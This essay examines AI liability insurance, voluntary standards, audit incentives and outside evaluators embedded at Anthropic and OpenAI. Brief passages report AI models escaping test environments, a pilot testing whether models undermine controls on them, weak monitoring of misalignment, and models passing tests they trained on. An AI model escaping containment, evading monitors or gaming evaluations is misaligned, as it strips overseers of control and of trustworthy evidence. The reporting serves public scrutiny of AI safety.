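| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, in a predictable pattern | Failures can arise in ways nobody foresaw |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One error can disrupt many companies |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per claim | A single incident can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to learn from | Data are scarce and uses vary widely |
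| Information | A clear view of the client's risk | Insurers struggle to check how clients manage AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers claims and that clients can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy buyers | Insurers are reluctant to promise large sums |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
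| Legality | Clear and settled law | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues rate maximum loss, average loss and information as the most serious problems, but stress that such ratings are subjective. They are less worried about loss frequency, because they expect AI to cause enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from. CSIS reports their ratings inconsistently, in one place listing loss frequency among the worst three.

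The average loss is hard to estimate because a single disaster can dominate it. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about C$800, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. If an insurer's records contain 1,000 claims of $800 each, one additional claim of $1.5 billion raises the average from $800 to about $1.5 million. An insurer with only a few years of data can't tell which figure to use.

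Lack of information matters most for safety, because insurers can't reward precautions they don't know about. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in the market. It found that insurers collect little data on how clients use AI, and often don't know whether a client uses it.

### When one defect hits everyone

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many clients without losses can then cover the few who have them. But thousands of companies now build on the same few AI models. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

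Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year on average. The standard deviation measures how far a year's claims typically stray from that average:

standard deviation = *L* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

where *n* is the number of clients, *p* is each client's chance of a loss, *L* is the size of the loss, and *ρ* is the correlation between clients, which runs from 0 if their failures are unrelated to 1 if they all fail together. At a correlation of 0, the standard deviation is about $3 million, and $20 million would see the insurer through nearly every year. At just 0.05, it is about $22 million. At 1, it is almost $100 million, because the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

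To survive that year, the insurer needs about $1 billion in capital. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for the risk, the insurer has to collect $50 million a year on top of expected claims. Before expenses, each client would pay about $60,000 a year, compared with $10,500 if failures were unrelated.

Most of that $60,000 pays for a defect that only the developer can fix, though the deployer can limit the damage by checking the model's work. An insurer might even give a discount to clients that use an unpopular model, whether or not it is safer, because this would spread the insurer's risk.

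Correlated losses can also start outside the AI developer. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods and cause thousands of identical claims. But insurers worry most about the dependence on a few developers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re compares it to companies' reliance on a few cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026).

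CSIS thinks AI losses will be harder to insure than cyber losses, which it regards as mostly confined to individual organizations. Yet its own example of a correlated loss is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update crashed computers at companies around the world. Insurers still sold cyber cover after the outage, so correlated losses can make cover expensive and scarce without making it impossible. Some insurers may also cover only part of the risk. Agent Insured reports that Chubb covers certain isolated AI incidents but excludes those that could hit many clients at once.

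Repeated errors can also cause disputes within a single policy. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, ask whether an AI tool's repeated mistake counts as one claim or many. Suppose the tool costs each of 200 customers $50,000, and the policy pays up to $5 million per claim after a $100,000 deductible. If the losses count as one claim of $10 million, the insurer pays $5 million. If they count as 200 claims, each is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

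### Insurers that do inspect AI

A few insurers cover AI risks that others are excluding, and some of them examine the AI before insuring it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. The client and the insurer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the AI fails to meet it. Munich Re's experts examine the system beforehand and base the price on its error rate.

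For example, a lender might insure a tool that reads 100,000 mortgage documents a year with an agreed error rate of 2 percent. If the actual rate is 3 percent and each extra error costs $500, the lender loses $500,000, which the policy can cover even if no one sues. This design largely avoids the information problem, because both sides can measure the error rate. But it rewards reliability that customers already want, and a low error rate on mortgage documents does little to protect third parties.

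Armilla covers up to $25 million per client in legal costs and damages when an AI system makes errors or breaks regulations. It requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Armilla sells policies on behalf of Chaucer and Axis Capital, which pay the claims. Agents of this kind usually earn commission, so Chaucer and Axis need to make sure Armilla turns away bad risks.

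Testudo entered the market in January 2026 and covers medium and large deployers against lawsuits, including copyright and injury claims. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026 and sells it through other insurers, according to *Does my business insurance cover AI errors?* on Insure Your Agent, another anonymous website.

Established insurers have added AI coverage to some of their ordinary policies. CFC did so across seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley now asks clients structured questions about how they manage AI. AXA XL has offered an extension to its cyber policies since 2024, but mainly to companies that develop and deploy their own generative models, so a company that uses ChatGPT may get no coverage from it. According to CSIS, this is because only a client that controls its model can show an underwriter how the model was trained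 and tested.

Most insurers still have no settled way to judge a client's use of AI. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes "initial signs" that insurers consider a company's AI practices before offering cover. UK cyber insurers worry about employees who paste sensitive data into public chatbots, but have not agreed how to underwrite the risk (Sellers, in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*). TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports Aon's finding that insurers are mostly changing their policy wording and offering selected products rather than creating a broad new class of cover.

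The specialist market is also small. Its highest limits are $25 million to $50 million per client. The consulting firm Deloitte forecasts that AI insurance will bring in $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032, while cyber insurance already brings in more than $15 billion. The specialist insurers also do not seem to publish prices, so outsiders can't tell how much a safer client saves.

### AIUC-1

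AIUC comes closest to setting a safety standard. It insures AI agents for up to $50 million per client, but only if they have passed an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it developed itself. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, who worked with insurers at McKinsey before helping to run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (Fortune (2025)).

The standard's requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Outside evaluators test the agent every quarter. Quarterly testing suits AI better than an annual audit because a developer can replace the underlying model at any time, which can change how the agent behaves.

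ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026, so it could show customers both a certificate and an insurance policy. But passing the tests doesn't show how much a company had to improve to pass them, and one well-known client is little evidence of a wider effect.

There is no public evidence that certification lowers the premium, but AIUC requires it as a condition of cover. Suppose certification costs a startup $60,000 a year and wins it a customer worth $200,000 a year in profit. The startup will get certified even without a discount. But if a safeguard that the standard does not require would cost $40,000 a year and prevent another $50,000 of claims, the startup has no financial reason to add it unless the premium falls. The standard can bring careless companies up to a minimum, but only a risk-based premium would reward them for going further.

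AIUC also has a conflict of interest, since it sells insurance to the companies that meet its own standard. A lenient standard would attract more clients, and the resulting claims might not arrive for years. Outside evaluators help, but AIUC still decides what they test.

### Who insures the developers?

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Aon arranged the cover. The $300 million maximum is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement, and 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout took to be roughly the most insurers could cover for one company. Kalinich said the industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover developers of the most advanced models.

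An insurer with so little at stake has little reason to spend money on preventing a catastrophe. If a $2 million-a-year safeguard halved a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, insurers that owe at most $300 million would save only $1.5 million a year on average, less than the safeguard costs.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through a "captive", a subsidiary that a company funds to pay its own claims. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive avoids moral hazard because the developer still pays claims with its own money, and it can set money aside for victims. But it does not increase the developer's total assets, and it provides no independent inspection unless an outside reinsurer takes on part of the risk and asks for one.

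### Do exclusions make companies more careful?

A company that loses its AI cover has to pay for its own mistakes, which could make it more careful. CSIS takes the opposite view and describes exclusions as regulation "by withdrawal", because an insurer that refuses to cover AI cannot demand safeguards in return. (CSIS's sponsor for this work was Fathom, which promotes licensed private verification of AI systems and would benefit if insurers relied on such checks.)

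The company's assets determine which argument holds. Silent cover works like insurance at a flat rate, while an exclusion leaves the company uninsured. Replacing silent cover with an exclusion can therefore lead a company that can pay all its claims to buy the $40,000 safeguard. A company that can pay only a fifth of its claims still won't buy it, and its victims lose the insurer's money as well. Exclusions are most harmful where small deployers can hurt many strangers.

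Insurers providing silent cover rarely looked at their clients' AI, so exclusions have reduced scrutiny very little. But exclusions might remove an insurer's reason to start looking, because an insurer has to learn what causes AI claims only if it expects to pay them.

An exclusion also can't make managers more careful if they don't know about it. In the Geneva Association's early 2025 survey, more than 60 percent of medium and large companies believed their insurance already covered generative AI. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most clients have not checked whether this is still true. The article's keywords include Testudo, which gains if companies discover that they need its product.

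Companies that do find out may buy specialist cover, accept the risk or use less AI. CSIS fears many will use less, because business customers often require suppliers to carry insurance. But a supplier can meet a general insurance requirement with a policy that excludes AI, unless the customer specifically asks for AI cover. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. If they are right, more companies will be able to buy AI cover, but it will improve safety only if insurers check how clients use AI.

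## Have voluntary standards and private audits made firms safer?

An insurer or customer that can't inspect a company can ask it for a certificate showing that it follows a voluntary standard. Such a standard is a published set of practices that firms have no legal duty to adopt, and auditors check whether firms follow it. Chemical plants, car suppliers, shops and makers of electrical goods have used voluntary standards for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

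A standard can spread through an industry without making any firm safer. The firms that adopt it may have been safer already, or every firm may have been improving anyway. A fair test is

effect = change among adopters − change among similar firms that did not adopt

Suppose certified factories go from 4 injuries a year per 100 workers to 3, while similar uncertified factories go from 6 to 5. The certified factories have fewer injuries, but the rate fell by 1 in both groups, so this comparison shows no effect from certification.

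### What makes firms adopt a standard?

The chemical industry set its own standards because it was losing the public's trust. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for their competitors' accidents. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices, and required its members to take part.

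Fear of regulation probably helped. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the association drew up the program around the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act, and that the program has much in common with the accident-prevention duties Congress eventually imposed. Jennifer Nash adds that trade associations have taken on this role only in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

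Large customers helped spread ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. (This ISO is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, which writes AI exclusions.) To earn the certificate, a company has to set environmental goals, put people in charge of them and pass an outside audit. In 1999, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to adopt the standard over the next three to four years. A parts maker that sold half its output to Ford had a strong reason to comply even if it did not care about pollution.

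Shops follow the payment card industry's security standard because they want to accept cards. Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks maintain the standard, which sets rules for protecting card numbers. The networks' contracts impose these rules on banks, which impose them on shops through their own contracts. A retailer that sells $100 million of goods a year by card and keeps 3 percent as profit could lose $3 million a year if it could no longer accept cards, so it would spend $500,000 on compliance even if it thought half the rules were pointless.

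The card networks still had to use financial incentives to get merchants to meet the standard. In December 2006, Visa offered American banks $20 million in rewards and threatened fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that did not comply. A year later, Visa reported that 77 percent of its largest American merchants were compliant.

Fire insurers used their prices to encourage fire safety. In 1835, a Rhode Island mill owner, Zachariah Allen, made his mill more resistant to fire and asked for a lower premium. His insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners founded their own insurance company, which accepted only well-protected mills. By 1895, installers within 100 miles of Boston were using nine standards for sprinkler pipes. The next year, insurers helped found the National Fire Protection Association to settle on a single standard.

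Insurers also paid for product testing. In 1894, William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring for insurers at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers wanted its approval because insurers and city inspectors trusted it.

Governments later made much of this compulsory. After a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, the insurers' national association published a model building code for cities to enact. Cities and states also wrote the private electrical and fire codes into law. For many kinds of equipment, federal rules now require employers to use products that a recognized laboratory has approved.

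Standards were adopted more slowly when nobody with enough power insisted on them. During a fire in Baltimore, crews from other cities could not connect their hoses to the local hydrants, and the fire led to a national standard for the fittings. A century later, a federal study found that only 18 of the 48 largest American cities had installed hydrants that met it.

### Joining Responsible Care without improving

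Responsible Care set no limits on emissions. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check their results. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, until 1996. They added up each facility's releases after adjusting for how dangerous each chemical is:

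weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released / reportable quantity)

where the reportable quantity is the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action. It is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

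Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. This looks like adverse selection, though dirtier firms may also have joined because they had the most to learn. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their industries.

The second result is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. But this method relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. Membership grew from 130 firms to 160 between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The evidence that the program did not speed up its members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

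The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have had more effect on firms outside it, perhaps because activists and officials turned their attention to non-members.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results in two later studies. Using data up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. But using data up to 2005, they estimated that it cut accidents by about two thirds. If both estimates are right, the difference makes economic sense, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Sharing good practice may therefore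 be enough to prevent losses that a company already wants to avoid.

The chemical industry eventually tightened the program. A spokesman said in the student newspaper article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had by then replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for his employer, the Tuck School of Business, that successful programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often on third parties to check compliance.

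After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards for its members' plants and inspects them. It twice gave its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox find the comparison instructive, but they note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies to coordinate and that regulation had reduced economic competition among them. An AI company that tried to enforce standards on dozens of rivals would have neither advantage.

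### Did outside audits do better?

ISO 14001 requires an outside audit, and its record is better than Responsible Care's. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that members also pollute less on average. Potoski and Prakash think facilities take costly steps to get certified because they value the reputation that comes with the certificate.

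Facilities that seek a certificate differ from those that don't, so Potoski and Prakash had to model the decision to join as well as its results. Their estimate depends on that model being right. They also measured how well facilities obeyed existing law. A voluntary standard that helps firms meet their legal duties is useful, but AI companies have few legal duties on safety.

Studies of ISO 9001, a standard for managing quality, can test whether good management for customers also protects other people. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters with similar firms that had not adopted the standard. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The standard may have prevented some minor injuries but few serious ones.

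Government inspections seem to have improved safety more. In a 2012 study of workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random, Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that an inspection cut injuries by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. The random selection makes this result more reliable than the ISO 9001 result, because managers chose whether to adopt that standard. The inspectors also looked for hazards, while an ISO 9001 auditor mostly checks whether a company follows its own procedures.

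Companies certified under the payment card security standard often stop meeting it before their next audit. Verizon, which sells compliance assessments, found that 55 percent of the organizations it assessed in 2016 met every requirement between annual audits. By 2019 the share had dropped to 28 percent. In late 2013, hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, roughly two months after an auditor had certified it.

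Verizon has also reported that none of the breached companies it investigated were fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because investigators looking back after a theft can usually find a violation of at least one of the hundreds of rules that apply. Comparing breach rates at compliant and non-compliant companies would be a better test, but the card networks have not published the data needed to do this.

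The card networks had a clearer success when they changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit card in an American shop, the loss fell on whichever side, bank or shop, had not switched to chip technology. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76 percent at shops that had made the switch. Visa had an interest in making the program look good, and some criminals moved to online purchases, where chips don't help. Still, the rule rewarded any shop that installed the right equipment, without requiring an auditor's opinion. The networks could impose it because banks and shops had both signed contracts with them, and a private rule like this can't bind people who haven't signed one.

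Insurers' fire codes probably helped make fires that burned down whole districts rare in the 20th century. But nobody ran a controlled comparison when the codes were introduced, and cities also gained motorized fire engines, better water supplies and more buildings of steel and concrete. Because cities turned so many of the insurers' standards into law, we can't tell from this history how much the standards would have achieved if they had stayed voluntary.

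### When the audited firm chooses the auditor

Most certified companies hire and pay their own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. An auditor that earns $50,000 a year from a client, and could keep the client for five more years, risks $250,000 in fees by failing it. If an undeserved pass has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $12.5 million to make honesty more profitable. More competition among auditors makes the problem worse if it helps unhappy clients switch. It could make auditors stricter if the people who rely on certificates chose the auditors, since those people want accuracy.

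Vehicle inspections in New York State are a good test case for private audits because the garages that do them compete for customers. A driver whose car fails the emissions test pays for repairs, while other people breathe most of the pollution if it passes. Victor Bennett and three colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. State rules restricted the price of a test, so garages had few ways to compete other than leniency. AI auditors could also compete on price, speed or expertise, which might make leniency less important to them.

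Evidence from credit ratings is less settled. Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate their risk of default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, took a larger share. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Kee-Hong Bae and two colleagues (2015) reexamined the question and attributed the pattern to differences between industries, not to competition from Fitch.

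Competition between raters has led to stricter standards in at least one case. When Standard & Poor's began rating insurance companies, a market long led by A.M. Best, it set stricter requirements than Best for a similar rating, according to a 2012 study by Neil Doherty and two colleagues. A strict rating was worth buying because it distinguished strong insurers from weaker ones. This works when customers know which rater is strict and care about the difference.

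Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) tested what happens when firms can't choose their auditors, in a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to arrange and pay for a yearly pollution audit. About half the plants in the experiment kept this system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

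Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. The new arrangements made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Plants under the new arrangements also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

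Many of the same audit firms worked under both systems and measured accurately when they had an incentive to, so incompetence can't explain the false reports. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. Plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could punish them. Random assignment might do much less for a certificate that carries no penalty.

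### A management certificate for AI

The closest AI equivalent of ISO 14001 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. To be certified, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider whom they could affect, assign responsibility and review its own performance. The company hires an outside certifier to check that it does so, and decides which of its products the certificate covers. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. By contrast, AIUC-1, the standard from an AI insurer, requires quarterly tests of the AI agent itself.

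Large technology companies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 quickly. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Both sell to corporations that already ask suppliers for security certificates, so another certificate cost little compared with the business it might bring in. Microsoft has since added the standard to its requirements for some AI suppliers, as Ford and General Motors did with ISO 14001.

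No published study seems to have measured whether certified AI companies cause less harm. Such a study would be hard to do because AI companies don't have to report most incidents. King and Lenox could study chemical plants because the law required every sizable plant to report its emissions, and they warned that such an investigation would be almost impossible in many industries.

The record of the older ISO standards suggests modest benefits for a company's own operations. A firm that lists its AI systems for the first time may well find some that nobody was monitoring. But an auditor can check whether a developer has a process for assessing catastrophic risk without judging whether the assessment is right.

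### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outsiders in to make that harder judgment. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

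Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate and should not own shares in it. The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, meets this standard less clearly than METR does, because it has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude.

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to test whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

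The published terms differ mainly in what the company can keep out of the report:

| Evaluator | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether the findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and anything learned only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |
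| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. But it may not demand a redaction from Apollo Research just because a finding is unfavorable, according to the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

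The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because some of the models that escaped OpenAI's test environments in 2026 were unreleased. Outsiders will learn nothing about such models from Transluce's report, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the full version.

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees who know of a problem may therefore keep quiet. OpenAI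 told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but agrees it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

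Public alarm over the Hugging Face break-in, a competitor's example and the prospect of regulation encouraged adoption, as distrust and the threat of legislation had in the chemical industry.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been criticizing Anthropic for months before getting this access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere. It judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

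The next review dealt with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

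This review predates the new access and had weaker terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or insurer who had read only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

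Deeper access let METR learn more, but it could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

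Competition therefore gives firms a reason for secrecy, and possibly one for audits too. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of how it speeds up research would be valuable to a rival and could make a race more dangerous. But outside experts can't check METR's reasoning, so readers have to trust its conclusions. METR reduced this problem by listing, as far as it could, which important evidence it was and was not free to discuss.

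METR published another disagreement the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, a warning system that Anthropic designed and operated may have failed to trigger.

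These evaluators do not behave like New York's garages. METR found fault with Anthropic in May, and by October Anthropic had given it more access. OpenAI then chose METR too. A developer may gain more credibility from a strict evaluator than from a lenient one, as strong insurers did from a strict rating, at least while researchers and journalists are watching closely. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing power.

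But evaluators depend on developers for access even when they don't depend on them for funding. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who take part and decides which further requests to grant, and the two organizations hope to agree on a broader assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. The auditors in Gujarat's experiment didn't have this incentive, because the firms they audited didn't control their next assignment. AI has no comparable central pool of auditors, and only a few groups have the expertise to join one. Proposals for state-licensed verifiers would address part of this problem.

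Evaluators could also compare developers if several agreed to the same exercise. METR did this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). The companies had to approve the release of non-public facts but could not block publication. When every major competitor takes part, none loses business by being the only one to admit a weakness, but any of them could decline the next round.

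Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the enthusiasm for auditing is premature. An auditor needs a claim to check and a method for checking it. Inspectors can test whether a fuel tank leaks, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers rarely make claims about this that an outsider could prove wrong. A model may do well on a published test because it learned to pass that test in training. Cotra would rather developers published their evidence, so that many researchers could debate it and work out what a standard should contain.

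These audits have so far had low stakes, which may be why the companies tolerate criticism so well. When an inspector finds a serious fault at a nuclear plant, the regulator can shut the plant down, but after METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, Anthropic remained free to keep selling its models.

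## What must government add for market pressure to work?

A regulator could turn an auditor's criticism into an order to stop selling a model, but governments also have milder ways to strengthen market pressure. The main proposals, from lightest to heaviest, repair different weaknesses:

| What government adds | The weakness it repairs | What officials have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer or stricter liability | Third parties struggle to make companies pay | Change the rules that courts apply |
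| Compulsory incident reports | Insurers and buyers cannot see the risk | Collect and share data |
| Licensed private verifiers | Outsiders cannot judge a system's safety | Set safety goals and supervise the verifiers |
| Compulsory insurance | Companies that could not pay for a disaster don't insure against it | Set the amount of cover and check that insurers can pay |
| A public backstop | No insurer can afford the worst losses | Promise taxpayers' money, ideally for a fee |

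### The case for adding nothing

Safety rules can go out of date before they take effect. The European Union's 2021 draft of its AI Act borrowed from ordinary product safety law. After ChatGPT came out the next year, lawmakers had to make major last-minute changes, as Hadfield (2026) recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

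*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues in detail against a central AI regulator. (Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers.) Several rules and bills covered only models above a threshold, usually of computing power. Many of these thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced. Agencies can also be underfunded even when both parties support their work. The US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, for example, has had too little funding and outdated computers.

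Ball shares the common worry about regulatory capture by AI companies but adds that many other groups would lobby too. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all lose work to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to ask for rules that slow AI down. They might demand that a licensed professional review everything an AI system produces in their field. A regulator's bad rules are also harder to escape, because companies can leave an insurer that insists on a useless precaution but can't switch regulators.

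These arguments are strongest against an agency that writes detailed technical rules, and weaker against liability or accident reporting, which don't require officials to know which precautions work. The slowness of government also doesn't give companies a reason to protect strangers. CSIS notes that Europe never settled who is liable for AI harm, so national courts and suppliers' contracts decide, much as in the United States. Ball doesn't want to leave the market alone either, and accepts that developers must bear a meaningful share of the harm they cause to others.

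### Making companies pay strangers

In early 2025, a draft report by California's advisers on frontier AI suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they cause. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) replied that insurance probably won't work without liability, since an insurer pays only what its client owes. The company whose $40,000 safeguard halves its $100,000 in expected claims saves $77,000 on its premium. If courts made it pay for only half of the harm, it would save about $38,000, which is less than the safeguard costs.

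Their comments, published by the Institute for Law & AI, add that liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which makes sense because companies often know which ones are cheap and effective. Developers and deployers could still divide the risk between themselves by contract, but they could not do this for harm to third parties, who are not part of the contract.

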